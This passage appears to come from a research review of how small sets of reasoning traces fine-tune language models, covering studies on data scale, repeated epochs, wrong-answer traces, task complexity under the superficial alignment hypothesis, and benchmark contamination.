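In *NaturalThoughts*, a study from Meta, Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of scale without careful selection. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on random samples of r1's answers to questions from a wide range of academic subjects. For comparison, they trained the same model on LIMO and on s1K with r1's traces.

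| Training set | Examples | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.1 | 29.0 |
| LIMO | 817 | 56.5 | 34.0 |
| s1K, r1's traces | 1,000 | 59.4 | 36.9 |
| Random | 1,000 | 57.8 | 37.1 |
| Random | 10,000 | 61.3 | 37.6 |
| Random | 100,000 | 67.5 | 42.5 |
| Random | 500,000 | 72.3 | 48.3 |

The thousand random examples did slightly better than LIMO on both tests and about as well as s1K. At 10,000 examples, choosing traces with a variety of reasoning strategies raised the MATH500 score from 61.3 to 63.5, while sampling evenly across subjects lowered it to 55.7. s1's evenly spread set had also done badly on AIME24.

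Both studies used models much smaller than those in s1 and LIMO, and small models may need more examples. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the random-sample test with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Increasing the number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000 raised its score only from 86.3 to 88.5 on MATH500 and from 63.5 to 67.6 on GPQA Diamond. These small gains fit the claim in s1 and LIMO much better than the results from the smaller models do.

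The latest OpenThoughts study, *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, is about agents, models that carry out tasks by issuing commands on a computer and reacting to the results. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recordings of a teacher model doing such tasks. Increasing the set from 31,600 recordings to 100,000 by having the teacher repeat the same tasks barely changed scores. They then had a language model rewrite the descriptions of 997 of the tasks into more than 21,000 versions, without adding new underlying problems. With these included, the same increase in size added 7.7 points on a sample of SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and 5.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work.

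Limited variety in the instructions seems to have been the main constraint, although adding task sources did not reliably help. The study doesn't test whether a thousand recordings would have been nearly enough, since this comparison starts at more than 30,000.

### Repeating a small set

In February 2026, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues made the best case so far for small datasets in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They argued that comparisons of dataset size should hold the amount of training fixed. With a batch size of one, the number of updates is the number of epochs times the number of distinct examples, so a budget of 51,200 updates allows one pass through 51,200 examples or 128 passes through 400.

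They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, none of them instruction-tuned, on long traces in mathematics, programming and other subjects. The scores below are for Olmo3-7B, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA. The last column is the share of tokens in the training traces that matched the model's top prediction.

| Epochs | Distinct examples | Average score | Training tokens predicted |
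|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 75.7% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 84.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 98.0% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 100.0% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 100.0% |

On the individual tests, training on 400 examples 128 times each scored 12 to 26 points higher than training on 51,200 examples once. By the last two rows, the model had memorized its training traces, meaning it could predict every next token in them. It solved more new problems, even though memorization is normally a sign of overfitting and the model did get worse at predicting traces it had not seen. Scores stopped improving at about the point of full memorization, so Kopiczko and colleagues suggest using it as a signal to stop training. For the other two models, training well past that point lowered scores. Qwen3-4B peaked at 29.1 after 8 epochs and had fallen to 12.4 by 128.

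Much of the improvement came from the model finishing more of its answers, since an unfinished answer scores zero however good its reasoning is. Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its answers within the 30,000-token limit after one epoch and 89% after 32 epochs.

The detailed GPQA results separate the two effects. After one epoch, the model finished 31% of its answers and got 43% of those right, for an overall score of 13%. After 16 epochs, it finished 99% and got 41% of those right, for a score of 40%. Accuracy among finished answers hardly changed, but the questions the one-epoch model finished were probably easier. If so, the 16-epoch model was about as accurate on a harder set of questions, and its reasoning may also have improved somewhat.

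Repeated training also worked on traces with wrong answers. Kopiczko and colleagues split one teacher's traces by whether the final answer was correct and trained a separate model on 400 of each kind for 16 epochs. The model trained on wrong answers scored 40.0 on AIME24, compared with 37.3 for the model trained on correct ones, and also scored higher on GPQA. They suggest the wrong traces came from harder problems, which may have made up for the errors. The result fits s1's success with a training set in which nearly half the answers were wrong.

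### Counting updates

Sun and colleagues found that larger sets do better, and Kopiczko and colleagues found the opposite, but the two experiments held different things fixed. Sun and colleagues used five epochs throughout, so their 20,000-example model had about 3,100 updates, while their 100-example model had about 16. The 100-example model's score of 8.3 is therefore poor evidence that 100 examples are too few, since the cause may be the small number of updates. LIMO's experiment with set sizes has the same weakness.

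The two studies' update counts can't be compared directly, because each update averages over 32 examples in Sun and colleagues' study and uses only one in Kopiczko and colleagues', but passes through the data can. Sun and colleagues' models all saw every example five times, whereas the large set in Kopiczko and colleagues' headline comparison had a single pass. This makes it an unusually weak baseline, since Guha and colleagues used five epochs for their largest sets and Li and colleagues used eight.

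More distinct examples can still help when the number of epochs stays the same. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B for 16 epochs on traces from a strong teacher, Qwen3-8B, and its average score rose from 26.1 with 400 examples to 35.5 with 1,600. With a weak teacher, Qwen3-0.6B, the score went from 20.6 to 20.8. The larger sets again had four times as many updates, but the extra updates can't explain the whole gain with the strong teacher. At 25,600 updates, the model scored 35.5 after 16 epochs on 1,600 of the strong teacher's examples and 30.1 after 32 epochs on 800.

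With a fixed amount of computing time, training repeatedly on a small set is much better than making one pass through a large one. With more time and a good teacher model, adding examples helps as long as the model still trains on each of them several times.

It is harder to say how much the extra examples contribute by themselves. Guha and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for different sizes, which should have made their comparison fairer to small sets. But their settings give a 1,000-example set only about 75 updates, compared with 315 for s1 and about 1,200 for their own sets of 31,600. They never used more than 13 epochs, while Olmo3-7B kept improving until somewhere between 16 and 32. None of these studies trained a 32-billion-parameter model on both 1,000 and 20,000 examples, long enough for performance to level off in both cases. So the 11-point advantage of 10,000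 examples over 1,000 in Sun and colleagues' results may come partly from longer training.

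## Was the reasoning already in the model?

Whether a model needs 400 examples or 20,000, that is very little data compared with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. In March 2026, Zitong Yang, who had co-written s1, argued in the dissertation *Continually self-improving AI* that if a thousand examples can bring out strong reasoning, the ability must already be in the pretrained weights. On this view, fine-tuning only gets the model to write out its working. Yang infers that no post-training (training after pretraining, including SFT and reinforcement learning) can bring out an ability that pretraining did not supply.

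This argument runs together three claims:

1. The model already has the knowledge that the problems require.
2. A small amount of added information makes that knowledge usable.
3. The examples teach only a form of response, and no mathematics.

Any of these could be true without the others. A model might know every theorem it needs and still need a lot of training to combine them. And a small amount of new information might be a missing theorem, which is mathematical content rather than form.

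### What the starting model could already solve

If the starting model already has the knowledge, it should sometimes solve a problem when given many attempts. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, the paper behind Sky-T1, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this on the olympiad-level problems in OlympiadBench. They sampled 128 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and several other models, and checked how often at least one of the first few was right. After fine-tuning on 17,000 of r1's traces, the models did about as well in one attempt as they had in 2 to 16. Llama-3.1-8B, which had solved under 10% of the problems even with eight attempts, gained very little.

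So fine-tuning helped most where the model could already find a correct solution now and then. It is less clear that this explains the s1 and LIMO results on the hardest problems. When Sun and colleagues re-scored the published models, the starting model solved the hard AIME24 problems in one of 96 attempts, or about 1%, and s1.1 solved them in 31%. At a success rate of 1%, sixteen attempts per problem would solve at most 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or 15%, of those problems. Because the 1% rests on a single success, the true rate could be several times higher, but the starting model could still barely solve these problems.

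### How much information the model needs

The claim about small amounts of information was too vague to test until Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, gave it an exact form. In their definition, a task T is a range of inputs with a rule for scoring the outputs. Its complexity at performance level δ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program P that scores at least δ:

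C(T, δ) = min { len(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

A program that solves 90% of school word problems by itself would have to contain everything it needs to understand language, plan a solution and calculate. It would presumably be very long. A program that can also read the weights θ of a language model may be much shorter:

C(T, δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }

The difference is the amount of information the model contains about the task:

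I(T, δ; θ) = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ)

Under this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many tasks with a high C(T, δ) have a low C(T, δ | θ) when θ is a pretrained model.

No procedure can compute the shortest length exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs that worked. The length of each one is an upper limit on the shortest length. Some programs contained a compressed prompt, some a small set of extra weights, and some compressed training examples, on which the program fine-tuned the model before answering. The researchers counted the Python script in the length, but not standard software libraries. They had no good way to estimate C(T, δ), the length without a model, so I(T, δ; θ) remains unmeasured.

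The tests covered translation, instruction-following and mathematics. The mathematics test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic and are far easier than AIME problems.

| Model | Weights | Program size, approx. | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | pretrained | 545 bytes | 72.2 |
| Olmo3-32B | pretrained | 151 kilobytes | 78.4 |
| Olmo3-7B | random | best of any size | 1.1 |
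| Olmo3-7B | pretrained | 625 kilobytes | 67.6 |
| SmolLM3-3B | pretrained | 6.2 gigabytes | 58.4 |
| SmolLM3-3B | post-trained | about 1 kilobyte | 82.8 |

The gap between random and pretrained weights is good evidence that pretraining supplies most of what these problems require. The 545-byte program is also very small, especially since its script alone takes up several hundred bytes. Without any adaptation, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. Part of the jump to 72.2% probably comes from the model learning that it should answer the question, which is what LIMA meant by format.

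SmolLM3 fits the hypothesis much less well. The program that reached its best score was as large as a complete new set of weights, which is about 6 gigabytes for 3 billion parameters at 16 bits each. A shorter program may exist, but the search did not find one. On instruction-following, the pretrained models needed programs of a megabyte or more to reach their best scores.

After post-training, about a kilobyte was enough. Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this to mean that post-training made the existing ability easier to reach. They also note that the post-training data for both SmolLM3 and Olmo3 included GSM8K training problems, so some of the effect may come from practice on the same task. s1 and LIMO also started from a post-trained model. A small fine-tuning set is therefore weak evidence that *pretraining* supplied the ability, since the earlier post-training may have contributed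 much of it.

Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Nathan Lambert (2025) had objected to the hypothesis on other grounds. They argued that if the ability is already in the model, a few examples should bring performance to its maximum, but on many tasks performance keeps rising with more tuning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis must be stated for a particular level of performance, because a short program may reach a high score even if the last few points need far more information. With Olmo3-32B, their largest programs did not score substantially higher than the 78.4% reached by the 151-kilobyte program.

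This reply works, but it weakens the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program must be, or how high the score must be, for the adaptation to count as superficial. The dispute then becomes one about the shape of the curve of score against program length. For competition mathematics, the steady gains on hard problems from larger training sets suggest that the score keeps rising over a wide range of program lengths.

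Program length also shows why the number of examples is a poor measure of information. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared three sets of solutions that averaged 426, 1,337 and 9,062 tokens. A thousand solutions from the shortest set contain about 0.4 million tokens, while a thousand from the longest contain about 9.1 million, or 36 megabytes of text at roughly four bytes per token. The traces in s1K are also long, so its text is probably ten megabytes or more, at least 60 times the size of the 151-kilobyte program.

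Compression narrows the gap. A token that the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so a token with a probability of 50% takes one bit and a token with a probability of 99% takes about 0.014. If the average were half a bit per token, a thousand of the longest solutions would take up about 570 kilobytes and a thousand of the shortest about 27. The half-bit average is only a guess, but the ratio between the two sizes does not depend on it.

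The same arithmetic applies to LIMO's claim to have used 1% of the data, which counts examples rather than tokens. The 426-token solutions came from NuminaMath, the source of LIMO's 100,000-example baseline. If LIMO's traces were about as long as those in the 9,062-token set, its 817 examples contained about 17% as many tokens as the baseline.

### Ways of working and facts

Most experiments on what the examples teach damage the training traces and measure how much worse the student model performs. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, then repeated the training with altered versions of those traces and, separately, with an equal number of traces that had wrong answers. The average below covers four mathematics tests, including AIME24 and MATH500.

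| Training traces | AIME24 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Correct, unaltered | 40.0 | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 30.0 | 63.1 |
| Half of the digits random | 36.7 | 64.2 |
| 70% of the digits random | 30.0 | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| No reasoning keywords | 33.3 | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 23.3 | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, final solution kept | 13.3 | 49.5 |
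| All steps swapped for steps from other traces | 10.0 | 44.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a reasoning trace matters and its content hardly does. A student model trained on traces with 70% of the digits randomised, which made the arithmetic false, still achieved more than half of the gain from intact traces. A student trained on traces with shuffled steps showed no gain, and more than 92% of its answers opened with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

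The keyword result is relevant to LIMO, whose formula based 45% of a solution's score on checking words and tentative words. Removing such words lowered accuracy by only about three points, so they are probably a sign of good reasoning rather than its cause. But the conclusion about content goes a little too far. When every digit in the traces was random, the student could solve almost nothing, so the traces must contain enough sound arithmetic to keep it from learning to write nonsense.

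Yu and colleagues ran a larger test of wrong answers. They had Qwen3-4B solve 3,000 problems 16 times each, which produced 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect traces, and trained separate students on each group. Over five mathematics tests, the students trained on incorrect traces improved 94.7% as much as those trained on correct ones. They also improved on the problems in their training set. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 21.5 points on those problems after training on wrong answers to them, compared with 23.3 after training on correct answers. If the students had mainly been memorizing answers, the wrong ones should have made them worse.

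Another of their experiments is more informative, because it used problems that the student could already solve. They found 444 problems that Qwen3-8B-Base got right in at least seven of eight attempts, and 643 for Qwen3-14B-Base. Training on many traces for these problems improved the models about as much as training on 3,000 random problems. The students can't have learned the answers to problems they had failed before, since the set contained almost none.

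Yu and colleagues' behavioral hypothesis is that the traces mainly teach a model to organize what it already knows into sustained, step-by-step work. They concede that many of their wrong traces were nearly right, with an arithmetic slip or an index that started at 2 instead of 1. Such a trace still demonstrates sound mathematics. Their student models were also small and mostly base models (without instruction tuning), so learning to answer in an orderly way may account for much of the gain.

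The evidence is fairly strong that the traces teach ways of working more than facts. They may still teach more than form, because knowing when to check a result or abandon an approach is a skill, and a model that learns it can solve problems it could not solve before.

### Teachers and starting models

One objection is that the student may have got its reasoning from a teacher, such as r1, that learned it through reinforcement learning. The best reply is that the teacher's mathematical knowledge seems to matter little, given the results with wrong answers and easy problems. In Yu and colleagues' tests, an ordinary instruction-tuned teacher from another family, Gemma3-12B-it, also raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 19.1 to 38.5. But the 20-point gap between s1 and s1.1 shows that the choice of teacher can matter a lot.

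Task complexity helps explain how both sides can be right. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure it by the length of the finished program, not by the work of finding it. A safe's combination is only a few digits long, even if it takes many hours to find. Likewise, a thousand traces may contain little information that the student model lacks, even if training a teacher model to write them took a huge amount of reinforcement learning.

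A second objection is that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had already gone through post-training, which might have taught it to reason. However, it did not show the visible habits of a reasoning model before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues found that its AIME24 answers averaged 825 tokens and contained no reasoning keywords. After fine-tuning, they averaged 15,902 tokens and 261 keywords. Kopiczko and colleagues also showed that base models can learn from 400 examples. Instruction tuning therefore isn't necessary for large gains, though it may still have contributed to the scores of s1 and LIMO.

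The results also depend on the model family. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same traces, first the 1,337-token set and then the 9,062-token set.

| Student | No fine-tuning | Medium traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 30.3 |

Llama also improved, so the effect isn't limited to Qwen, but the long traces added almost nothing to its gain. This fits the view that a model can only use demonstrations that build on what it can already do.

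Being a Qwen model is not enough either. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on s1K with r1's traces, and its average over four mathematics tests fell from 24.6 to 16.6. When they instead used the same data to reward the model for each next step that resembled r1's, the average rose to 27.6. The smaller model could evidently learn something useful from the thousand solutions, but not by being trained to copy the full traces. It is unclear why Kopiczko and colleagues' models, which were no larger, did so well with ordinary SFT.

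### Memorized test problems

The model may have already memorized some of the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and counted how often the models completed the rest word for word.

| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 20.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 13.3% | 0% |
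| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% |

These completions are hard to explain unless the Qwen models had seen many of the problems in training. The group did not run its main tests on the 32-billion-parameter model that s1 and LIMO used, but that model belongs to the same family and may well have seen the same text.

Memorization can also make useless training look effective. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, its MATH500 score rose noticeably. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have seen, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces might also help a model recall solutions it had memorized. LIMO's comparison of Qwen1.5 with Qwen2.5 is therefore weaker evidence about knowledge, because it used AIME24 and MATH500, the two tests with signs of leakage.

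The best evidence against this concern comes from AIME 2025, which shows no such signs of leakage. LIMO and s1.1 also did well on that test, so leaked problems can't account for most of their ability. Leaks may still have inflated the older scores by an unknown amount.

The arithmetic experiment also bears on Yang's claim that pretraining sets the ceiling. After training with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher on five- and ten-step problems than the best of its 16 attempts before training. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the model extending its already accurate single-step arithmetic to longer calculations. If "latent" covers any ability that a model could build from skills it already has, Yang's claim is hard to refute, but it gives little indication of how much training that would take.
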